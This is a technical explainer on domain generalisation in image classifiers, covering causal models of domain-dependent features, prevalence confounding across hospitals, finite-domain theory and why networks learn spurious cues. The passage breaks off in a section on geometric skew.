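# Domain-dependent and domain-invariant features in classifiers, and why features caused by the domain reduce accuracy on new domains

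## What makes a feature domain-dependent or domain-invariant?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that do not. Developers fit it to examples with known labels, often collected from several hospitals, cameras or laboratories because one source rarely has enough. They then want to use the classifier at places that supplied no examples, a task called domain generalisation. Much of the research on this task starts from the observation that an input carries information both about what it depicts and about where and how it was recorded.

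A chest X-ray contains both domain-invariant and domain-dependent features. A white patch in the lung, which radiologists call an opacity, is domain-invariant because it comes from the patient, whose fluid or inflamed tissue absorbs more of the beam than air does. The overall contrast is domain-dependent because it comes largely from the hospital's scanner, exposure settings and software. If the same patient had gone to a different hospital, the patch would still be there, but the contrast would probably differ. The survey *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same distinction between disease-relevant content, which determines the label, and background features that the acquisition process adds. One of its examples is a pair of chest X-ray collections, Montgomery and Shenzhen, made with different devices under different conditions.

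### The basic terms

A domain is a source or setting of data collection with its own data distribution. In *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets from real applications, P_d is the distribution of domain d, and the training data follow the mixture Σ q_d P_d over the training domains, where q_d is the share of the data from domain d. In domain generalisation, the test domains and the training domains do not overlap. Researchers partly choose what counts as a domain. In this benchmark, each domain is a hospital for the tumour slides (5 hospitals), a camera for the wildlife photographs (323 cameras) and a user for the product reviews (2,586 users).

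The object is the thing that an input depicts, here one patient's chest on one day, and the label is the class that the classifier should predict. Pooled training means choosing the classifier f that minimises the average loss over all n training examples together:

(1/n) × the sum over i of loss(y_i, f(x_i))

Here x_i is an input and y_i is its label. This method is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), and *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness* (Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, 2017) calls the result the pooled estimator. The formula doesn't include the domain, so a hospital that sends ten times as many images counts ten times as much, and a classifier can use scanner contrast wherever contrast correlates with the label.

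In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples from the training domains. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples from domains that the classifier has not seen, and the generalisation gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy. In *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021) trained a network to detect pneumonia on X-rays from two public collections and tested it on a third, called RSNA. They added a misleading feature to the training collections by moving every image without pneumonia downwards, by a different distance in each collection, and left the test images unchanged. The network trained on both collections reached 79.8% and 81.8% on them and 55.1% on RSNA, where guessing would give 50%. The gap between the mean ID accuracy and the OOD accuracy is therefore 25.7 percentage points. Failure to transfer does not account for all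 of the gap, because even a network trained on RSNA itself reached only 73.8%, about 7 points below the mean ID accuracy.

### A causal model of the two kinds of feature

Mahajan and colleagues describe how such data arise with a structural causal model, which is a list of equations, one per variable, with each variable's direct causes on the right-hand side. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. An arrow from A to B usually means that forcing A to different values changes the likelihood of B while everything else stays constant (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020, *Causality matters in medical imaging*). The first equation in Mahajan and colleagues' model produces the object.

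o = g_o(y_true, ε_o, ε_od)

The true condition y_true (pneumonia or not) helps determine the state of the chest being imaged. The two noise terms represent all other differences between patients. The term ε_o is independent of the domain, while ε_od is correlated with it, as when one hospital serves an older town. Diagrams of the model show this correlation as a dashed line between domain and object, since neither affects the other.

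x_c = g_xc(o)

The object features x_c, which the paper calls causal features, depend only on the object. This equation contains no d and no noise, so every recording of one object has the same x_c. The opacity in the lung is one of these features.

x_a = g_xa(d, o, ε_xa)

Domain-dependent features x_a, such as scanner contrast, have an arrow from the domain d, an arrow from the object and some chance variation of their own. The object has an arrow to x_a because the same exposure setting can give different results on a slight patient and a heavy one. This arrow is optional, because the independence results would stay the same if x_a held only the scanner's settings and the next equation combined them with the patient.

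x = g_x(x_c, x_a, ε_x)

Both kinds of feature affect the pixels x. The classifier receives only x, in which opacity and contrast are already mixed, so it must separate them to use one without the other.

y = h(x_c, ε_y)

The label y comes from the object features, with some labelling error ε_y. For example, a radiologist bases a diagnosis on the lung rather than on the image's contrast.

These equations give "recorded in another hospital" an exact meaning. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an intervention changes a variable's value without changing its causes, and that the change passes on to its effects. Suppose we change d from hospital A to hospital B and keep the object o. The equation for x_c does not contain d, so the opacity stays the same. The equation for x_a does, so the contrast changes, and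 the pixels change with it. The result is a counterfactual input, an image of the same chest that may never have been taken. This differs from taking images from hospital B's archive, which would also change the patients.

The model also implies that the label is independent of the domain once x_c is known:

P(y | x_c, d) = P(y | x_c)

This is because only ε_y can still vary in the last equation once x_c is fixed, and the model assumes that ε_y is independent of the domain. A classifier that could recover x_c would therefore need no correction for the hospital, which is why object features are appealing.

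This independence assumption can fail when sites label their data differently. Following Castro and colleagues, *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine* lists three ways in which medical datasets shift between sites, which may have different patients, different scanners or different annotators. The equations above include different patients through ε_od and different scanners through g_xa, but they don't include different annotators. If radiologists at one hospital call a faint patch pneumonia and those at another do not, the label depends on the hospital even for identical lungs.

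A second difficulty is that the label may be an effect of the image or closer to its cause. Castro and colleagues suggest a test: if editing the image digitally could have changed the annotation, then the image causes the annotation. A dermatologist's visual verdict of "suspicious" on a skin lesion passes this test, but a biopsy result does not. The equation for y therefore fits the verdict, whereas a biopsy label is closer to y_true, the cause of the image. Mahajan and colleagues state that their independence results hold for either choice, but with a biopsy label this one holds only if the object features determine the diagnosis, or at least the disease is equally common in every domain. But *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* reports that 27 of the 103 cases from Emory University were malignant, compared with 36 of 78 in the Duke test set and 447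 of 449 from a third source, iCAD. By Bayes' rule, a mass whose appearance fits both diagnoses equally well is malignant with a probability of about 26% in the first sample and over 99% in the last. Knowing the domain therefore helps a good deal in predicting the diagnosis, even when the object features are known perfectly.

The equations also don't determine which measurable quantity x_c is. Mahajan and colleagues prove that several versions of x_c fit the same data equally well, even if the data include the objects' identities and the outcomes of interventions on the domain. In their counterexample, x_c can be any invertible function of the object, so the candidates differ only in how they encode the same information. Still, no procedure can recover a unique set of object features without further assumptions.

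This model draws on earlier work by Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen, who built on work by Gong and colleagues from 2016. They divided the hidden features of an image into core features and style features, such as brightness, image quality or posture. In their equations, an outside intervention, written Δ, can change the style features but not the core features. In one example, a network decides whether a person in a photograph wears glasses. They made the pictures with glasses lower in quality than the others in the training set and higher in the test set, and the error rate rose from 2% on data like the training data to 65% on the altered data. They used an identifier that sometimes shows that two pictures are of the same person, and did not assume that the domain was recorded. Mahajan and colleagues kept the idea of the object, made the domains explicit, and allowed objects to vary with the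 domain even within the same true class.

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen also acknowledge in a footnote that whether a feature is core or style can depend on the circumstances. For example, one could treat grey as part of being an elephant, or count a coloured elephant as an elephant too. Whoever writes the equations has to decide what the object is before x_c means anything, because that choice can't be derived from the equations.

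### Domain-dependent is not the same as spurious

In the model so far, only object features cause the label, but other features can also help predict it. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) start from such cases in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*. They sort features by whether they vary with the domain and whether they predict the label, both judged over the population of all possible domains rather than the few in a training set. The wildlife photographs provide an example of each of the four combinations.

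| | Predicts the label across all domains | Does not predict the label across all domains |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of the domain | The animal in the foreground | The direction the animal faces |
| Depends on the domain | The habitat, such as savanna or forest | Small details of one camera's view, such as two trees or three |

A camera trap stays in one place, so the same animal in front of another camera would have a different background. The habitat shown in the background is therefore domain-dependent. It still helps predict the species in photos from new cameras, because wild African elephants live in Kenyan savanna but not in Guatemalan forest. This makes habitat a robust domain-dependent feature. The number of trees is also domain-dependent, but it is spurious, because any link between it and the species is an accident of which cameras were in the training set. Gao and colleagues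 also class as spurious the colour of the stain on tissue slides, which varies with each hospital's technique, and the gain setting of a microphone that records birdsong.

The causal model also accounts for habitat. Objects may be correlated with domains, as elephants are with Kenyan cameras, so a feature in x_a can predict the label without causing it. Habitat adds nothing when the photograph shows the animal clearly, because x_c is then known, but it can add a lot in the many photographs that are blurred or show half an animal behind a bush.

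A domain-invariant feature isn't necessarily useful for classification. The direction an animal faces, for example, has about the same distribution at every camera but doesn't help identify the species. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, note that a feature can also be stable across all the training domains because they share an acquisition process or a preprocessing artefact, and still contribute nothing to the prediction. If three hospitals use the same software, the traces it leaves in their images will look like a property of X-rays in general until images are added from a fourth hospital that uses different software.

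In this scheme, "robust" describes an average across domains. Suppose each domain is a hospital, and a feature points towards the right label in nine hospitals but the wrong one in a tenth. The feature is still associated with the label over the whole population, so it counts as robust, even though relying on it may cause errors at the tenth hospital. This definition fits the stated aim of Gao and colleagues, which is good average performance on unseen domains rather than a guarantee for the worst one.

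### Invariant mechanism and invariant distribution

The two schemes classify some features differently. In Camelyon17, a dataset of lymph-node slides from breast-cancer patients, most patients at two of the three training hospitals have cancer at the earlier stage pN1, while nearly half of those at the third have the later stage pN2. The stage correlates with how the tumour looks under the microscope, so the distribution of these tumour features differs between hospitals, and Gao and colleagues class them as domain-dependent. In the causal model they are object features, because the tumour would look the same if another hospital had prepared the slide, apart from differences such as the colour of the stain.

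"Invariant" has two meanings here. A feature has an invariant mechanism if the process that produces it does not depend on the domain. For object features, this means that x_c is independent of d given the object o. A feature has an invariant distribution if each of its values is equally common in every domain, which means that x_c is unconditionally independent of d. A weaker version requires equal distributions only within each class, so that x_c is independent of d given y. Below, "domain-invariant feature" means a feature with an invariant mechanism unless the text refers to a distribution.

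Causal theory assumes that the distribution of a cause carries no information about the mechanism that turns the cause into its effect, which is a reason to treat the two separately. Castro and colleagues call this principle independence of cause and mechanism. Here, patients are the cause and x_c is the effect. A hospital's patients can become older or sicker while disease still produces opacities in the same way, so the mechanism can stay invariant when the distribution of patients changes.

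This is normal in medicine. In the breast-mass data, the Emory patients were younger than the Duke patients and the iCAD patients were older, and the share of malignant cases also differed greatly. Comparing only patients with the same diagnosis removes the difference in malignancy but not the difference in age. Similarly, people from different places may write the digit 7 differently. Mahajan and colleagues show this formally. In their model, object features are not generally independent of the domain, either overall or within a class, because the object is correlated with the domain. Independence is guaranteed only for a fixed object.

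The reverse case also occurs, where a feature has equal distributions although the domain helps to produce it. The same paper constructs one with a few numbers. The object feature x_c decides the label, which is 1 if x_c is at least 0. The classifier sees two quantities, x_1 = x_c + α and x_2 = α, where α is an offset that belongs to the domain, like a scanner's brightness setting. The two training domains have different offsets and also different objects:

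| | Offset α | x_c in class 1 | x_c in class 0 | x_1 in class 1 | x_1 in class 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Test domain | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

All values are spread evenly over their ranges. In training, the difference in objects cancels the difference in offsets, so x_1 has the same distribution within each class in both training domains. A search for features with equal distributions would pick x_1, which contains the offset, and reject x_c, which does not. A cut at x_1 = 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In the test domain, where the offset is 0, the same cut correctly classifies only a quarter of class 1, and overall accuracy is 62.5%. A classifier that uses the difference x_1 − x_2, which equals x_c, is correct on every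 example in all three domains.

Such an exact cancellation is unlikely in real hospitals, but the example shows that neither kind of invariance implies the other.

In practice, comparing distributions requires only a set of images from each domain, but checking a mechanism requires the same object recorded in two domains, such as one tissue slide scanned on two machines. Few datasets have such pairs, though researchers can create them. In Rotated MNIST, each domain shows handwritten digits rotated by a different angle, and every image has an exact counterpart in the other domains. Chen and colleagues treat each training image as its own object and artificially alter its style to imitate other domains. How well this works depends on how closely these changes resemble those a new scanner or camera would make.

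## Why does pooling domains make their features predict the label?

In the causal model above, scanner contrast has no influence on whether a patient has pneumonia. It can still predict pneumonia in pooled data, because hospitals differ in the share of their patients who have it. If an image's contrast helps identify the hospital, it also helps predict whether the patient has pneumonia, whatever the lungs look like. This would be true even for a learner that had unlimited examples and always found the most accurate rule, so a larger network or a better training algorithm would not remove the problem.

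### An invented example with two hospitals

In an invented example, hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 images. 80% of the patients in A are ill, compared with 10% in B. Each hospital's scanner leaves its own mark in the corner of every image. The mark identifies the hospital, but it doesn't help predict illness within either hospital, because every image there has the same mark. The images also show a lung sign in 75% of ill patients and 25% of healthy patients at every hospital, so predicting illness from the sign is correct 75% of the time.

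Bayes' rule combines the two pieces of evidence by addition, provided that the sign works equally well in both hospitals:

log-odds(ill) = log-likelihood ratio of the sign + log prior odds of the hospital

The odds are the probability of illness divided by the probability of health. The likelihood ratio is how often ill patients show a given finding divided by how often healthy patients do. It is 0.75/0.25 = 3 when the sign is present and 1/3 when it is absent, so the sign adds ln 3, about 1.10, to the log odds when present and subtracts it when absent. The prior odds, before anyone looks at the lungs, are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in A (logarithm 1.39) and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 in B (logarithm −2.20).

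The most accurate rule labels a patient ill whenever the log-odds of illness are above zero. In A they are at least 1.39 − 1.10 = 0.29, so the rule labels every patient ill. In B they are at most −2.20 + 1.10 = −1.10, so it labels every patient healthy. The best pooled rule therefore uses only the mark and ignores the lung sign. It is right for 80% of A's patients and 90% of B's, or 85% overall, while a rule using only the sign would be right for 75%.

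Suppose a third hospital, C, uses the same scanner as B, and half its patients are ill. The pooled rule classifies all of them as healthy, so its accuracy is 50%, while the lung sign would still give 75%. But at any new hospital with B's scanner, the rule's accuracy is 100% minus the share of ill patients, so it beats the lung sign wherever fewer than a quarter of patients are ill.

Testing on new images from A and B would not reveal the failure at C, because the rule is more accurate on those images. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) similarly finds that in regression, learning a spurious correlation can lower the loss on test data from the training distribution. On data where the core and spurious features are independent, however, a lower bound on the loss rises as the learned correlation gets stronger.

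Splitting the 85% accuracy by hospital and diagnosis reveals the problem. The rule is right for all 800 ill patients in A and all 900 healthy patients in B, and wrong for all 200 healthy patients in A and all 100 ill patients in B. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call the patients the rule gets right the shortcut group and those it gets wrong the leftover group. They argue that using physiological features correctly should not lower accuracy in any group. If adding a second hospital to the training data raises accuracy in the shortcut group and lowers it in the leftover group, that is strong evidence that the classifier is using the hospital.

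### What changes when the lung sign is more reliable

The result depends on how good the object feature is. If the lung sign is right 95% of the time, its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and it adds or subtracts 2.94. This outweighs the prior log-odds of either hospital, so the most accurate rule follows the sign for every patient. It scores 95% at A, B and C, and the mark never changes a decision. The mark does still change the probabilities:

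| Scanner mark | Lung sign | Probability of illness, 75% sign | Probability of illness, 95% sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Present | 92.3% | 98.7% |
| A | Absent | 57.1% | 17.4% |
| B | Present | 25.0% | 67.9% |
| B | Absent | 3.6% | 0.6% |

At hospital C, the true probability of illness is 95% when the better sign is present and 5% when it is absent. The pooled classifier would give 67.9% and 0.6%. Its yes-or-no answers would be as accurate as before, but a clinic that rechecks everyone with a predicted risk above 2% would send home all patients without the sign, including the 5% who are ill. Training usually minimises a loss that depends on the probabilities, so the mark lowers the training loss even when it changes no decision.

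In intermediate cases, the mark can replace the sign in only one hospital. A sign that is right 85% of the time has a likelihood ratio of about 5.7, which is enough to overturn the prior odds of 4 in A but not the prior odds of 1/9 in B. The best pooled rule therefore follows the sign in A and ignores it in B, which gives an overall accuracy of 87.5%. At C, this rule would again be right 50% of the time, compared with 85% for the sign alone.

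This is consistent with the model of Mahajan and colleagues, in which the label is independent of the domain once the object features x_c are known. The mark adds information only because the lung sign doesn't establish the diagnosis with certainty. If the sign were perfect, its likelihood ratio would be infinite and knowing the hospital would add nothing. In real images, blur, noise or poor exposure can hide part of x_c, and the harder the disease is to see, the more a perfect learner gains from recognising the hospital.

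### Which part of the pooled answer goes wrong

For any set of domains, the probability that a perfect pooled learner assigns to a label is a weighted average over the domains:

P(y | x) = the sum over d of P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

The weight P(d | x) is the probability that image x came from domain d. If the image reveals its domain, one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, so the learner uses a separate rule for each hospital, even without hospital labels. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) state in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that the best pooled training can achieve is the Bayes classifier of the "average" domain. A Bayes classifier is the most accurate rule possible given the true probabilities. Their formula weights domains equally, while ordinary pooling weights images equally, but the two agree when each hospital contributes the same number of images.

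The failure at C comes entirely from the prior odds. *Beyond Invariance* (2022) formalizes this with a label y and a nuisance factor z, such as the scanner. It assumes that p(x | y, z), the distribution of images for each combination of label and scanner, stays the same everywhere, and that only p(y, z), the frequency of each combination, changes. One can then correct the classifier's probabilities by dividing out the training frequencies and multiplying in the new ones. For an image with B's mark and the 75% sign present, the pooled odds are 1/3. Dividing by B's prior odds of 1/9 gives 3, and multiplying by C's prior odds of 1 leaves odds of 3, which is the correct probability of 75%. The probabilities therefore still contained the evidence from the lungs, although it was lost in the yes-or-no decisions. The correction requires some knowledge of the new hospital, which the method in *Beyond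 Invariance* gets from a small set of unlabelled images taken there.

### Differences in prevalence in real collections

Prevalence is the share of patients who have a disease. The invented figures of 80% and 10% are extreme for a single disease, but large relative differences are common. Compton and colleagues give the prevalence of several diagnoses in four public collections of chest X-rays, including these:

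| Label | MIMIC | CheXpert | NIH | PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 6.82% | 2.43% | 1.31% | 4.84% |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 11.83% | 26.01% | 2.11% | 1.23% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 4.19% | 9.25% | 4.66% | 0.31% |
| Any of seven diseases | 50.73% | 70.35% | 28.04% | 23.03% |

The last row comes closest to the invented example. In an equal mixture of CheXpert and PadChest, a rule that labelled every CheXpert image diseased and every PadChest image healthy would score about 74%, compared with 53% for labelling everything healthy. Each single disease has a prevalence below 50% in all four collections, so knowing only the collection would never make a given disease more likely than not. The collection could still change the answer in doubtful cases. The prior odds of pneumothorax are about 33 times higher in CheXpert than in PadChest, so the same faint finding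 may make pneumothorax probable in a CheXpert image but improbable in a PadChest image.

Some of these differences may come from the labels rather than the patients, since the collections weren't all labeled in the same way. Either kind of difference lets a model trained on the pooled data use the collection to predict the label.

The problem also occurs in text. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) describes it for clinical notes from two sources and calls it confounding by provenance. The sources differ in the prevalence of the positive class, and the prevalence within each source also changes between training and testing. Without that change, using the source would continue to improve accuracy. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for simulating such changes, gives the example of an acronym characteristic of one hospital's notes.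 A system may learn to associate the acronym with how common an outcome is at that hospital, and then make wrong predictions when the prevalences differ from those in training.

In an extreme case, every participant from one site has the same label. *Demographic Confounding in Voice-Based Parkinson Disease Screening* reports that all 62 Canadian participants in a set of voice recordings had Parkinson's disease. The prior odds of Parkinson's for that site are infinite, so no evidence from a voice could outweigh them. A perfect learner that recognised the Canadian recordings would label them all as Parkinson's without using the voice.

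The site alone can predict the label nearly as well as a scan does. In *A general prediction model for the detection of ADHD and Autism*, a model that received only the site predicted attention deficit hyperactivity disorder with 66.0% accuracy, against 67.4% for models trained on brain scans. The scan models could therefore have reached most of their accuracy by relying on the site, though this doesn't prove that they did. Stronger evidence that models rely on the site comes from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, where artificially widening the difference in pneumonia prevalence between two pooled hospital systems improved networks' results on those two systems but not on a third.

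One remedy is to discard images until the prevalences match, which Compton and colleagues do by removing healthy cases from the collection with the lower prevalence. In the invented example, B would keep all 100 of its ill patients but only 25 of its 900 healthy ones. The mark then no longer helps predict who is ill, since 80% of the patients at both hospitals are. But the sign is right only 75% of the time, so the most accurate rule is now to call everyone ill, which scores 80% in training and 50% at hospital C. The best rule would follow the sign only if between 25% and 75% of the patients at each hospital were ill, which would require discarding some of A's ill patients as well.

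### Why a few domains can mislead more than many

If hospitals with B's scanner usually had few ill patients, perhaps because small clinics bought that model, the mark would be a robust feature and worth using. But if scanner and prevalence are unrelated across all hospitals, the mark correlates with the label in the pool only by chance, because the pool contains just two hospitals. Gao and colleagues call this a finite-domain effect, meaning that a feature independent of the label across all domains can be correlated with it in a small sample of them.

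When we pool only a few hospitals, some quirks of their scanners can match disease prevalence by chance. Suppose a scanner can have any of 500 quirks, such as a rounded corner or a faint grid, and each quirk is present at half of all hospitals, regardless of how ill their patients are. We pool four hospitals, two with high prevalence and two with low. A given quirk has a 1 in 16 chance of appearing at both high-prevalence hospitals and neither low-prevalence one, and the same chance of the reverse, so about 62 of the 500 quirks will separate high from low prevalence perfectly. With 20 hospitals, ten of each kind, the chance that a given quirk does this falls to about 1 in 524,000, and probably none of the 500 will.

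Collecting more images at the same four hospitals doesn't help, because each new image repeats its hospital's quirks. For features that the domain fixes, the effective sample size is the number of domains, so even a million images per hospital would leave about 62 perfect but meaningless predictors. More images do remove accidental correlations with features that vary from one image to the next, such as the direction an animal faces.

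Adding another domain to the training pool can break a false link between the mark and the label. Suppose we add hospital C, whose images have the same mark as B's, so the pooled learner can't distinguish the two hospitals. Of their 2,000 images, 800 show the lung sign, 450 from ill patients and 350 from healthy ones. The best rule for images with this mark is now to follow the lung sign, which is right 75% of the time. This raises accuracy at C from 50% to 75% but lowers it at B from 90% to 75%.

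B loses accuracy because the pooled classifier applies one rule to two hospitals that need different ones. Zhu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much accuracy a learner could gain from information about the domain. The bound is the probability that the pooled and informed rules disagree, with each disagreement weighted by how much more probable the informed rule's answer is than the second most probable answer. Here the two rules disagree only on B's 300 images with the sign, which are 15% of the 2,000. For those images, "healthy" has a probability of 75% and "ill" 25%, so the weight is 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.15 × 0.5, or 7.5 percentage points, which is exactly the difference between the pooled rule's accuracy of 75% and the informed rule's average of 82.5%.

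### The linear model of Gao and colleagues

Gao and colleagues calculate the harm from having few domains in a model whose output is a number rather than a class. Each domain d has a list μ_d of p_dom attributes. Of these, p_robust are robust (μ_robust), meaning they affect the output, as a camera's habitat affects which species appear. The rest are spurious (μ_spu) and have no effect on it. Each attribute is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², so the robust and spurious attributes are unrelated across the whole population of domains.

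An example from domain d contains a noisy version of each attribute:

x_robust = μ_robust + noise, and x_spu = μ_spu + noise

The noise has variance σ² and differs from example to example. The ratio γ² = τ²/σ² compares how much domains differ from one another with how much examples differ within a domain. The input also contains object features x_obj and irrelevant features x_noise, whose distributions are the same in every domain. The output is

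y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + ε

where the vectors β_obj and β_robust hold the true weights, the dots mean multiplying matching entries and adding them up, and ε is random error with variance σ_ε². The true weights of the spurious attributes are zero. The learner fits a linear model by least squares to D training domains, with infinitely many examples from each.

OOD risk here means the average squared error over the whole population of domains. The oracle is the linear model with the lowest possible OOD risk, which is also what training would produce with infinitely many domains. Even the oracle makes errors, because it sees the attributes only through noise. Its risk is σ_ε² + τ²‖β_robust‖²/(1 + γ²), where ‖β_robust‖² is the sum of the squared robust weights. The excess risk of a trained model is its OOD risk minus the oracle's. According to Theorem 1, if D is smaller than p_dom,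 then averaged over random draws of the training domains,

excess OOD risk ≥ τ²γ²‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²) × (1 − D/p_dom)

The proof by Gao and colleagues treats each domain's attributes as a point μ_d in a space with p_dom dimensions. The points for the D training domains span at most D dimensions, which leaves at least p_dom − D perpendicular directions in which every training domain has the value zero. These directions form the null space of the matrix M, the average of μ_d μ_dᵀ over the training domains, which means that M sends them to zero.

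Along a null direction, the inputs vary within each domain only through noise unrelated to y, so least squares gives the direction a weight of zero. A new domain will generally have a nonzero value there. If the true weights have a component b in that direction, this value changes the output but not the prediction, and the resulting squared error averages τ²b². The oracle weight is bγ²/(1 + γ²), which leaves an error of τ²b²/(1 + γ²), so the excess error of least squares is τ²b²γ²/(1 + γ²).

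The last step is to sum this over all the null directions. The training domains are random and no direction is special, so the null space contains on average a fraction (p_dom − D)/p_dom of the squared length of the true weights, which is the factor 1 − D/p_dom. The other D directions can only add to the excess risk, and the proof counts their contribution as zero, so the result is a lower bound.

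The spurious weights arise for the same reason. The learned weights lie entirely within the directions the training domains span, and those directions mix robust and spurious attributes. In training, a camera's habitat always occurs with the same arrangement of trees, so the model can infer part of the habitat from the trees. Gao and colleagues describe this as memorising pairs of robust and spurious attributes.

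### How large the effect is in this model

Gao and colleagues simulate data with 5 robust and 500 spurious attributes, so p_dom = 505, and set γ² = 10. The ratio of the bound to the oracle's error from feature noise is γ²(1 − D/p_dom). With D = 50 training domains, the ratio is 10 × (1 − 50/505), or about 9.0. It falls to about 5.0 with 250 domains and reaches zero only at 505.

If σ² and ‖β_robust‖² are 1 and we leave out ε, which affects every model equally, the oracle's error is 10/11, or 0.91. The pooled model's average error on new domains is at least 0.91 + 8.19 = 9.10. On the training domains, the formulas in the proof give the pooled model an average error of at most D/p_dom, about 0.10, because it has 50 directions in which to fit 50 domains and can average the noise over hundreds of attributes. So the pooled model looks about nine times better than the oracle in in-distribution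 tests but is ten times worse on new domains.

In simulations with 100,000 total examples, the ordinary model's OOD error was high with few domains and fell slowly as the number of domains grew, as the theorem predicts. The bound also depends on p_dom, so removing spurious attributes from the data should have a similar effect to adding domains. This is the idea behind the paper's targeted augmentations.

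If β_robust is zero, the bound is also zero, and with infinite data the model recovers the object weights exactly and gives the domain attributes no weight. An accidental correlation between attributes is harmful here only if the domain also affects the output, just as the scanner marks were informative only because A and B had different prevalences. The two-hospital example is worse in one respect, because the mark can displace the lung sign altogether, whereas the linear model's weights on the object features are always correct.

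### How far the theorem reaches

Theorem 1 covers linear regression with squared error, so its ninefold ratio can't be converted into percentage points of classification accuracy. A neural network builds its own features from the pixels, so it isn't clear what p_dom would be for a real scanner. Gao and colleagues think real problems typically have fewer domains than domain-dependent dimensions. This is plausible for their tissue slides from 3 training hospitals and their bird recordings from 9 microphones, but harder to judge for their 243 training cameras. All the attributes also vary equally in the model. If brightness and contrast account for most of the difference between real scanners, the effective number of dimensions could be much smaller than the number of attributes.

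Assuming infinite data per domain isolates the effect of having few domains, but real datasets are finite, so a model may also memorise individual examples. The theorem also assumes that training and test domains are drawn at random from one population. Hospitals that share data are rarely a random sample of all hospitals, and the theorem doesn't cover a new hospital of a kind that could never have been in the pool.

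In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) extend part of the argument to classifiers that need not be linear. They assume that at least one available classifier has a reasonably low error in every domain. The number of domains a learner must see to find a classifier that works in nearly all new domains then depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension. This is the size of the largest set of domains such that, for every way of splitting the set in two, some available classifier does well on the first part and badly on the second. If this dimension is large, doing well on the training domains is weak evidence that a classifier will do well on others.

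With n training domains and a domain shattering dimension of k, they show that the share of new domains where the learner misses its error target falls roughly in proportion to k/n. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general, though the proof uses a slightly larger family of domains and a stricter target. Once each domain has enough examples to estimate the classifiers' errors on it, further improvement depends on the number of domains.

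Dwork and colleagues' guarantee is for a method that minimises the error on the worst training domain, and they point out that pooled training may fail in the same setting. Suppose that one classifier has a 30% error in every domain, and another has no errors in half of the domains and a 50% error in the others. Pooled training would choose the second however many domains there were, because its average error is only 25%, even though it is no better than guessing in half of them.

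## Why do trained networks use domain features when object features would suffice?

In the two-hospital example, a perfect learner gained from the scanner's mark only because the lung sign was sometimes wrong. Yet networks often rely on domain features even when object features alone determine the label. For example, a camel's shape is enough to identify it, but a network trained mostly on camels in sand and cows on grass loses much of its accuracy when the backgrounds are swapped.

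The explanation must lie in how training selects one of the many classifiers that fit the training data equally well. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied this selection in deliberately easy tasks. Below, "cue" means a spurious feature, such as the mark or the background, and "exceptions" means the training examples where the cue points to the wrong class. The cue's correlation p is the share of training examples where it points to the right class (0.85 in the two-hospital example).

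### What makes a task easy

Nagarajan and colleagues set five conditions, each of which rules out one explanation for why a classifier uses domain features. For each condition, they built a small task in which breaking only that condition makes a classifier fail.

| Condition | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Object features predict the label perfectly in every domain | The cue supplies information that the object features lack |
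| Object features have the same distribution in every domain | The new domain has harder objects, closer to the boundary between the classes |
| Within each class, the cue is independent of the object features | The cue and the object features have a special relationship in training that later breaks |
| The cue takes only two values in training | Many weak cues add up to a perfect predictor |
| The cue and the object features occupy separate inputs | The classifier can't use the object features without also picking up the cue |

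The first condition rules out the explanation in the previous section. In the theory, a straight boundary on the object features also separates the classes, so the cue isn't easier to learn on account of having a simpler boundary. The cue is also less reliable than the object features because it has exceptions.

The simplest task of this kind has one object feature and one cue, each equal to +1 or −1. The object feature always equals the label, and the cue usually does. All training examples lie on the four corners of a square. The maximum-margin classifier, which is the straight boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest example of either class, separates the corners by the object feature and ignores the cue. This holds even if the cue differs from the label in only one training example.

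However, the results on real images were different. Nagarajan and colleagues trained a maximum-margin classifier to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 50,000 random features computed from each image. They added a two-valued cue about a tenth as large as the image's feature vector. In every test image, the cue indicated the wrong class. As they raised the cue's correlation with the class in training from 50% to 100%, the classifier's accuracy on the test images fell steadily. The task met all five conditions, so the drop must have had a cause other than the explanations those conditions exclude.

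### Geometric skew

The first mechanism depends on how far examples lie from the decision boundary. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The maximum-margin classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training example in one class a score of at least 1 and every training example in the other a score of at most −1. The size of the weights here means their norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

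In an invented example, one number describes each patient's lungs. It is positive for ill patients, negative for healthy ones, and close to zero in faint cases. The cue is either +1 or −1. The majority is large enough to include faint cases only 0.2 from zero, while the few exceptions all lie at least 1 from zero.

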